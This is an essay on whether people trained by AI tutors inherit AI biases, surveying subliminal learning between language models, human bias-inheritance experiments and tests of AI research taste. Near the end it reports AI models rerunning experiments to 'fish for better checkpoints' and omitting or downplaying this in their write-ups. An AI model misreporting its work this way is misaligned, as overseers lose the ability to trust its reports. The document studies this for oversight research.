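### What subliminal learning says about people

Language models can pick up one another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

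If people learned this way, checking an AI tutor's lessons for bias would be almost impossible, because even a set of arithmetic exercises with no arguments in it could pass on a preference for the kinds of arguments AIs typically make.

The usual explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights, the internal numbers that produce a model's behaviour. Training adjusts these weights to make the model's output more like the examples. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and was then trained to like cats. That training also slightly changes the number sequences the teacher writes. When the student learns to imitate those sequences, its weights move in a similar direction, and it comes to like cats too. In a model that started with different weights, the changes needed to imitate the sequences may have nothing to do with cats.

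Later experiments found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but that the effect is usually much weaker without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in only a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked with small models and looked at the students that showed a clear effect. The chance of naming the teacher's favourite animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but by less than one point when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

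Two other studies found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to transfer a preference for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, and failed in both directions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student improved by almost 17 percentage points at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student barely changed.

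People are much less like an AI tutor than Llama is like Qwen. The two models have broadly similar designs and learn by adjusting their weights to predict the same text. A person shares no weights with the tutor and doesn't learn arithmetic by predicting every digit the tutor writes. These experiments therefore give almost no reason to think people would pick up a preference from unrelated exercises.

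Tang and colleagues point out that prose can carry more meaning than numbers, and they mention two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through text that researchers had filtered. People can also learn things from prose that it doesn't state. If every sound argument in a course is written confidently, learners may associate confidence with soundness, even if the tutor never praises confidence. But that is just learning from examples, and a careful reader could spot the pattern.

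Subliminal learning may matter more for how developers build the tutor, because they often train one model on another's output. If a judge and a tutor share a base model, training the tutor on the judge's output might pass on the judge's preferences, even after the developer has removed every obviously biased lesson. None of these experiments tested a preference for AI-typical work, so this is only a possibility.

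### Human teachers have favourites too

People already learn their standards from biased teachers. A statistician is likely to favor the methods of her own tradition when she teaches. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) notes a lot of evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' marking. If this kind of bias disqualified a teacher, nobody could train overseers.

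Learners may not be much more sceptical of an AI tutor's teaching than of a professor's. In a small study, *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and one with an AI, though the same person was behind both. Students doubted that the AI could care about them, but reported few consistent differences in how useful the feedback was.

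One AI tutor can teach a huge number of people, who would then lack the protection of having different teachers. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they learned the same blind spot and always miss the same cases, that rises to 20%.

Using tutors from several companies might not help much. In OpRaise's study, every pair of AI systems had an agreement score above 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, while their combined marks agreed with the human marks at only 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the university. Still, all three systems chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays. Human teaching can be concentrated too, especially in a small field where many newcomers take the same few courses. The scale of AI tutoring is a concern mainly if most overseers learn from AI and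 little else.

The other reply is that an AI tutor resembles the systems its students will oversee. A statistician's favouritism will lead her students into mistakes, but there is no particular reason for those mistakes to favour an AI system. In the example with 100 pairs, most of the mistakes favour one. This is a bit like a company training its own auditors. Even if the training is good and everyone is honest, the auditors may learn to see the company's habits as normal.

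This is the stronger reply, because it applies even if the tutor has only one student. But it depends on the tutor's preferences matching features of the unsound work that the student will later see, which nobody has tested. Human teachers could also have the opposite bias. If they react to AI-typical prose as the admissions staff did, their students may reject sound work because of how it reads. Rejecting sound work is often less dangerous than accepting unsound work, but a fair test of AI tutors would still have to compare them with human teachers who have this bias.

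## Whether people take on an AI's biases and keep them

An AI tutor that favours AI-typical work will produce lenient overseers only if its students come to share that preference. The tutor could influence their work without changing their preferences. Suppose it overrates reports that list many caveats. A student using the tutor might pass such a report because the tutor rates it highly, or might start writing reports with long lists of caveats. Neither would prove that the student now thinks caveats make research sound. It would be evidence of a shared preference if the student, months later and without the tutor, overrated a stranger's report because of its caveats.

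Much of the research on AI's influence measures only whether people follow its advice or whether their own work changes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, could explain why people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues moved towards a model's wrong answers while those answers were visible. A few experiments have also taken the AI away to see whether its influence lasts.

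### Mistakes that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of invented tissue samples. Each sample was a grid of dark and light cells. Some participants had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark, and the others had to call it positive if most were light.

In the second of their three experiments, 100 people classified 60 samples with advice from a supposed AI, while 99 people worked alone. The advice was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and right for all the others. Both groups then classified another 25 samples without advice.

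While the advice was on the screen, people got 35% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the advice disappeared, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. Some of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for the others.

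The after-effect was stronger in the third experiment. People got 37% of the misleading samples wrong with the AI and 33% wrong afterwards. Another group did the task alone first and got 7% wrong, then got 37% wrong with the AI, so practising alone didn't stop people from following bad advice. This group didn't do the task again without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether practice would have stopped them from keeping the error.

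Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the after-effect. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had advice and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Results on the other samples suggest they learned a new rule. Samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light reverse the proportions of the misleading ones, and people working alone found them about as easy. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI got only 2% of these wrong after it was gone. Carelessness should have led to more mistakes on both kinds of sample.

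### What a warning can do

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested whether people would resist the bias if they knew the AI could be wrong. They ran three more experiments with the same task, in which people saw 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was again wrong about one kind of sample, which made up 10 of the first 60.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added people who read the warning but had no help from the AI. The table shows how often each group got the misleading kind of sample wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions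 of the task.

| Experiment | What people were told | People | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be wrong or biased | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be wrong or biased | 81 | 32% | 15% |
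| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be wrong or biased, but no AI help | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment gives the best estimate of how much bias people kept, because it included a group that never used the AI. That group got 6% of the misleading samples wrong at the end. People who had used the AI without being warned got 24% wrong, 18 percentage points more. Those who had been warned got 15% wrong, 9 points more than the group that never used the AI, so the warning seems to have halved the inherited bias.

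In the last phase, unwarned people made significantly more errors than the group without AI and warned people did not, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning worked. But the two AI groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and the difference between the warned group and the group without AI would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. The warning probably helped, but some bias probably remained.

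The other experiments support this. In the second, the warning had a significant benefit over the whole task, with no sign that it faded once the AI was off. In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the later part of the assisted phase. But in all three, the people who read about the AI's errors ended up making between a third and two-thirds as many mistakes as those who read nothing about its accuracy.

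The wording seems to matter too. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" mean the same thing, but only the group that read about errors did clearly better than the group that read nothing, though the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The warnings also had no significant effect on how people classified the evenly split samples, so they may do less to stop a bias from spreading to new cases.

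Noticing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough to protect people. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used it said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. They still followed about a third of its bad advice, which can happen when people know roughly how often an AI is wrong but can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

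Here, anyone who took the warning seriously could look again and count the cells, at least roughly. A learner who hears that an AI tutor is sometimes wrong about safety arguments can't check it so easily. The warning might do little, or make the learner distrust good teaching as well as bad.

### A moved cutoff

People in these experiments may have learned something quite simple. Suppose a sample is positive if more than 50% of its cells are dark, and the AI wrongly calls every sample with 60% dark cells negative. Someone who moves the cutoff from 50% to 65% will copy this error exactly. They will also call evenly split samples negative and get everything else right.

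*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the AI's error in this kind of task can be described as a shifted threshold. If so, one change would produce both the copied errors and the spread to ambiguous samples. The last phase of its third experiment fits this account. On the mirror-image samples, where a shifted threshold would help, people who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors than people who hadn't (6% to 8%, compared with 13%).

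The warning about AI tutors depends on a change in the standard people judge by, and a moved cutoff is such a change. Overseers also use cutoffs, though vaguer ones, when they decide how much evidence is enough. An overseer who has seen a tutor accept many results from small tests might start accepting weaker evidence in general, even for kinds of claims the tutor never discussed.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* also describes a 2025 study by Vicente and colleagues, whose participants were more like overseers in training. The researchers gave some of 86 medical students help from a simulated AI that was right about most cases but always wrong about one difficult kind, then had all the students work alone. They report that students who had received help tended to repeat the AI's error and extend it to other cases. They also examined students' later accuracy on the kinds of case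 the AI had got right. Their statistical tests treated every answer as independent, although each student gave many. Ten answers from one student are weaker evidence than one answer from each of ten students, so the results are less certain than they seem.

Vicente and Matute mention a 2024 case study, conducted outside the laboratory, of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions. The clinicians' own decisions changed unintentionally, and the researchers believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. The study covered only one group, but they were professionals doing their normal work.

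### Bias that grows with repetition

The tissue experiments compare people before and after the AI is switched off. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tracked people's own judgements as they repeatedly interacted with a biased AI.

In Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. An initial group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were inconsistent, so the model could predict them better by relying on the one small regularity in them, a bias toward "more sad".

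Another 50 people then did the task 300 times with this model. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that set of faces, matter more. Before working with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials with the model and 61.4% in the last.

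People who saw other participants' answers instead of the model's showed no such effect, and their own first answers stayed close to 50%. But the human partners were also much less biased than the model, so this doesn't show that people are poor at passing on biases. Two further groups were misled about the source of the answers. Those who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. So both its stronger bias and people's belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed to the model's influence.

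A second experiment used moving dots. People estimated what percentage of the dots was moving to the right, and a simple algorithm then gave an estimate that was on average 25 percentage points too high. After 30 trials, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, people's estimates averaged about 5 points too high, and the error grew from block to block. People therefore absorbed perhaps a fifth of the algorithm's bias.

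The same experiment suggests that good tutors could help. An algorithm that always gave the correct percentage reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a follow-up the improvement averaged 3.6 points. People could tell that the accurate algorithm had influenced them but thought the biased one had influenced them less, although by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two effects were equally large. A learner may therefore adopt a tutor's odd preferences without realizing it.

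The third experiment gave people examples instead of advice. Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make photos of a financial manager, and 85% showed white men. They then had 100 people choose, from six faces of different races and sexes, the person most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before they saw the AI's pictures and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

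Of these results, this one comes closest to the case of a tutor that teaches by example, since nobody told the participants what to conclude and the pictures were gone when they made their choices. But they may have guessed that the experimenters were showing them pictures of financial managers for a purpose, and gone along with it. They also chose immediately after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that how long such biases last still needs research.

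### Who relies on AI most

A preference is probably easier to pass on to someone who has no firm standard yet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested something similar with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. All first learned what makes praise effective, such as mentioning a student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' comments met this standard, sometimes with help from GPT-4. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

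The table shows how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. The first row is a baseline from people who didn't see the AI's verdict, and they still got about half of these hard examples wrong.

| Help from the AI | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict with a written explanation | 75% | 80% |

A bare verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. A verdict with a written explanation raised it by 23 points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors, so most of the tutors' extra resistance disappeared when the AI gave reasons. Across the whole experiment, written explanations significantly increased reliance on wrong advice, while highlighting the relevant words did not. An AI tutor for overseers would nearly always give reasons.

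The tutors also overruled the AI more often than non-tutors did when it was right. Distrusting an AI's advice helps only if people distrust mainly the bad advice. Over the whole experiment, the tutors were correct 71% of the time, compared with 75% for non-tutors, and both groups would have done better to copy the AI.

These tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, were no more accurate than the people recruited online, so they weren't experts in the sense that matters for oversight. The experiment measured reliance only while the AI's verdict was visible, and participants never judged new comments afterwards. It gives some reason to think beginners are more exposed to an AI tutor's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they retain those mistakes.

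### Shared wording and shared ideas

Other research looks at what people produce. If AI tools make people's work more alike, they may also be making people think alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models reduce variety in language, perspective and reasoning. They report, for example, that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that college essays written by language models vary less than those written by students.

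Their evidence is best for language. On reasoning, they suggest that models trained to work through problems in explicit steps may discourage more intuitive or associative thinking. This is plausible, but it is mostly a prediction about users based on how the models work. Even the evidence on language is ambiguous, because a Reddit post that reads like a language model's writing may have been written by one, and the person who posted it may still write as before without the tool.

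Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, measured the form of people's work separately from the ideas in it. He studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. One measure compared the literal text of the programs in each contest. Another used a model that represents what code is meant to do, so two programs with the same method count as similar even if they use different names.

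After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the text of the programs in each contest became more alike, but their approaches on the whole did not. The most striking change was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a result. Programmers have long liked to use 42, after a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 92% by May 2026. Variable names and data-loading code also became more uniform, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

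Burtch suggests that people's work converges where they leave a choice to the AI but stays varied where they specify what they want. For example, a contestant may care a lot about the algorithm but not about the seed. If so, much of the uniformity people notice in AI-assisted work would not harm an overseer's judgement.

The same account is less reassuring about learners. Burtch notes that people may also let the AI choose the approach when they think it knows better, as someone who has come to be taught often will. Beginners don't yet know which choices matter, so they can't decide which ones to make themselves. Unlike most learners, Kaggle contestants also compete for the highest score, so they benefit from finding a different method and quickly see which methods don't work.

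The finding about approaches isn't completely clear either. Burtch estimated how much of the work in each contest was AI-written, and contests with more of it were also somewhat more uniform in approach by one of his two measures. The association was about half as strong as the one for text. This is weak evidence that AI narrows the range of ideas, since contests that attract a lot of AI use may differ in other ways, but it doesn't support the view that AI leaves that range unchanged.

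Changing what people write can sometimes change what they think. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which an AI writing assistant shifted its users' own opinions. A learner who regularly accepts a tutor's edits might similarly come to agree with them. But agreeing with the edits is a separate step from accepting them and needs its own evidence. Similar-looking reports from AI-taught overseers wouldn't be enough to establish it.

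### Readers who mark AI work down

People also have a bias against AI work, at least when they know AI produced it. In the experiment with the Queneau retellings, they chose GPT-4's version less often once they saw correct labels. University of Michigan research described in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) found that readers consistently judged creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped with it, even if the text was identical.

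This prejudice might make overseers stricter with AI research, but people can dislike a text because an AI wrote it and still believe it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Most participants believed the labels saying that an AI or a human expert had written the message, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive it was. The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

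In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, labeling an answer "AI" increased its influence. When people disagreed with an answer that came from other participants, they switched to it 11% of the time if they knew its real source and 32% of the time if they thought it came from an AI. The difference from creative writing makes sense, because readers care who wrote a story, while people judging faces quickly may assume a computer is better at it. Overseeing research looks more like judging faces, at least for technical questions. It is hard to say how much prejudice against AI would remain in people who had chosen an AI as their teacher.

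### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The best evidence that people don't easily take on an AI's biases comes from politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters in open debate. But people in such experiments discuss the topic because the researchers ask them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to fit its arguments into people's ordinary use of it.

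The researchers built a chatbot similar to the popular ones, and 3,160 American voters took part. After four weeks of getting used to it, some of them spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version argued only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. Others used a normal version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

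Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys also didn't show the covert effect building up over time, whereas the bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiments grew.

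The main reason seems to be that basic income rarely came up. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week, but on average each had only two or three that mentioned it over the whole eight weeks. Two-fifths of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small.

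A tutor wouldn't have this problem. Someone learning to evaluate research would discuss what makes research good in every lesson, and the tutor's preferences could affect each example and each mark. In this respect, tutoring is closer to a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.10.

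About 60% of that shift lasted three weeks, although the second estimate is rather uncertain and the participants kept using the chatbot for other things. This is the longest follow-up in any of these experiments. However, it measured an opinion about social media, and someone can change an opinion without changing how they judge the evidence for it. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to take a side, whereas an AI tutor that favors AI-typical work would usually not argue for that preference and might express it less consistently.

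Neither political result rules out students taking on a tutor's biases, but the eight-week result counts against the idea that people absorb whatever an AI they use every day favours. A bias that appears in only a few lessons out of a hundred might have little effect.

### From minutes to months

No experiment described here resembles the training of an expert. The 2026 tissue experiments that were run online took about 14 minutes, so the bias that people "kept" had lasted a few minutes at most. The samples had a clear right answer that people could see for themselves. The AI's bias concerned a mixture of colours, about which nobody had a prior view, whereas a learner's ideas about good research come from years of reading and from other teachers.

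People might take on an AI's biases more readily when the work is harder. If they copied an AI's error about which colour was more common, even though they could do the task almost perfectly alone, they might copy more when they have no independent way to check. A tutor would also explain its standard, let the learner practise it and reward them for applying it correctly. These teaching methods help lessons last, and they should work for a bad standard too.

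Long training also gives learners more chances to notice a pattern and reject it. They will read work the tutor didn't choose, argue with colleagues and see some admired results fail. Participants in the simple experiments had no such chances, and after the AI was turned off they got no further instruction that might have corrected them.

Forecasting gives a hint of whether experienced people take on a model's biases in a richer setting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of forecasters on Metaculus, a website for predicting events. Before ChatGPT, the patterns of human and model errors had a correlation of 0.87, probably because the models had learned from the same news and commentary as the forecasters. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters had been taking on the models' biases, their errors should have remained similar to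 the models' errors or become more similar. Forecasters may have learned about the models' biases and corrected for them, although the paper allows for other explanations.

The paper also describes how an AI that has inherited a human bias can confirm it in someone who might otherwise have grown out of it. If learners already tend to trust confident writing, for instance, an AI tutor with the same bias could reinforce that tendency just by agreeing with them. A comparison of learners before and after the course might then show no change.

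On present evidence, it seems fairly likely that learners would pick up at least part of an AI tutor's strong and consistent preference during a course. It is much harder to say whether they would still have it after a year of other work, which probably depends on how often they get feedback that corrects them. Forecasters find out what happened, and Kaggle contestants see their scores. But an overseer who accepts a weak safety argument may get no such feedback, because an unsafe system can run for a long time without a visible failure.

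## Where AI-typical work is good and where its quality is hard to check

A learner who picks up an AI tutor's preferences is worse off only where those preferences differ from what is sound. The fourth premise, that they do differ, is hard to test because it requires a way to judge what is sound without relying on the AI. Games have winners and computers can check proofs, but research is harder to judge, and people have to act on some safety arguments before anyone can test them. AI-typical work is excellent in the fields that are easiest to check, and the case for the fourth premise gets stronger as checking gets harder.

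### Games

Go players have been learning from machines that outplay them since 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose after AI overtook people. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

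The measure is a little circular, because a program will rate people more highly if they copy programs. That would be a serious problem in most fields, but it matters less in Go because the moves programs prefer win games against the best human players, so a player who chooses more of those moves is very probably improving.

Chess offers a more deliberate example of teaching. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that were missing from human games, and kept the ones that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles, though with so few players and no comparison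 group, practice might explain some of the improvement. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that they had not learned from human games, and they had good reason to want to learn it because AlphaZero's moves win games.

But even a program that beats every human can have a serious blind spot. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without being good at Go. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. Their program lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, while KataGo kept playing as if the stones were safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned this strategy and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

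A student who trusted KataGo's assessment of such a position would learn something false. Human players show no sign of having picked up this flaw, probably because the position is rare in ordinary games and a person can see that the ring is in danger. The example is more worrying for fields where learners can't check the AI's judgment themselves, because KataGo's excellent results didn't reveal the problem and it took a deliberate search to find it.

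### Proofs and code

Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly than games. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. AI systems now write proofs of difficult theorems that pass this check. The theorem is true whether the proof is elegant or ugly, and whether a learner comes to like or hate its style.

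A proof assistant can't check whether a theorem states what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The author also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A person has to notice this omission, so some judgement is needed even in the field where work is easiest to check.

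Tests do a similar job for code, though less completely, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. They can still correct a biased judge. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the failures in its own programs, but running the tests would have caught every one of them. An overseer who has learned GPT-5's preferences in code but also runs the tests will do little damage on the cases they cover.

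Most reasoning has no such check, and it is less clear what "AI-typical reasoning" means there. It might mean habits such as dividing a question into parts, giving each part about the same space, attaching a caveat to each point and settling on a moderate conclusion. All of these are useful at times. The lab in the earlier example improved by two answers on a 50-question test. A response with these habits might give a paragraph each to the choice of questions, the size of the model, the cost of the method and the size of the sample, though only the sample size matters much. A reader who has learned to value coverage might prefer this response to a single blunt sentence saying the improvement could be luck, although the blunt sentence is more useful.

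### Research ideas

AI-typical research is becoming a large part of what overseers have to judge. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes an investigation by the evaluator METR as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities because of AI's contribution.

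*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* describes the kinds of ideas models tend to produce. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, itself one of the nine, sorted all the ideas by motivation and method.

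| Kind of idea | Published papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

For example, if the earlier papers described two ways of detecting false answers, a model would often propose combining them, while a human team might be more likely to look for a kind of false answer that both miss.

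The instructions probably explain some of this difference, because asking the models to look for gaps across the papers encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, whereas nobody had selected among the models' ideas. Individual AI ideas weren't necessarily worse, since the sorting model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones.

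The main risk is therefore that a learner will develop narrow taste, rather than bad taste. Someone who learned from these models might overrate a plan to combine two safety methods and underrate a plan to test whether both fail. AI reviewers also seem to be biased against papers that expose problems, which would reinforce this tendency.

Giving AI agents different starting points may widen their range of ideas. In Anthropic's experiment, nine Claude agents did best when each started from a different suggestion, even a vague one. Without these suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human researchers' score.

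Anthropic also suggests that agents with poor research taste could make up for it by running a huge number of cheap experiments. If that happened, the agents relied heavily on the score to choose among ideas. The second-best method scored 0.75 on new maths tasks but made coding performance worse, which only the extra test revealed. A learner could study the winning methods closely and still not know how to pick a good idea when there is no score.

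### Experiments with a score

The strongest evidence for AI's research taste comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems about topics such as choosing training data. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them so that programming skill would matter little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

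Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing a researcher needs. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt on each problem (uncertainty interval 1.15 to 4.37). For problems like these, Opus 5.5 would be a good choice for a student to learn from.

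In a sample of 540 final submissions from the models, none had a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of all the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. Good human researchers also seem to combine existing methods when the goal is to raise a score, so a preference for doing this isn't always a fault.

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of about 1.7, had a bad habit of rarely repeating experiments. In the strongest human runs, people began by repeating the same training run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this check is the same mistake as being impressed by two extra correct answers out of 50. The habit did less harm than it might have because Jaffe and Sherburn had deliberately chosen problems with quick and reliable scoring. A learner who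 copied it on noisier problems could quite often mistake chance for improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Still, we would expect such drops if the models depend on a score to identify their good ideas.

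Scoring the work doesn't guarantee that it is honest, either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for the extra time its method took, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

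Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, so reporting only that run will make the method seem to have gained 1.5 points. The transcripts indicate that both models recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its own.

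Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups contained nothing directly untrue. Even a reader with perfect judgment of prose and argument could have missed the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol's report, because the evidence was in the logs. Asking how many runs there were is a useful habit here, but a tutor that learned from write-ups like these would be unlikely to teach it.

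### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no automatic score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other got a 1.

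The agents needed almost no help with the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But they gave up on those hypotheses after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and concluded from their failure that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

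How the agents handled criticism is especially relevant to teaching. They could send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into their own system never recommended acceptance. When a reviewer objected to the whole design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest. David Africa, who graded the other paper, found the writing "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. The agents added caveats instead of thinking again, though in most work caveats may be a decent sign of careful thinking. A learner who had come to like caveats would have rated the later drafts more highly, even though the basic problem remained.

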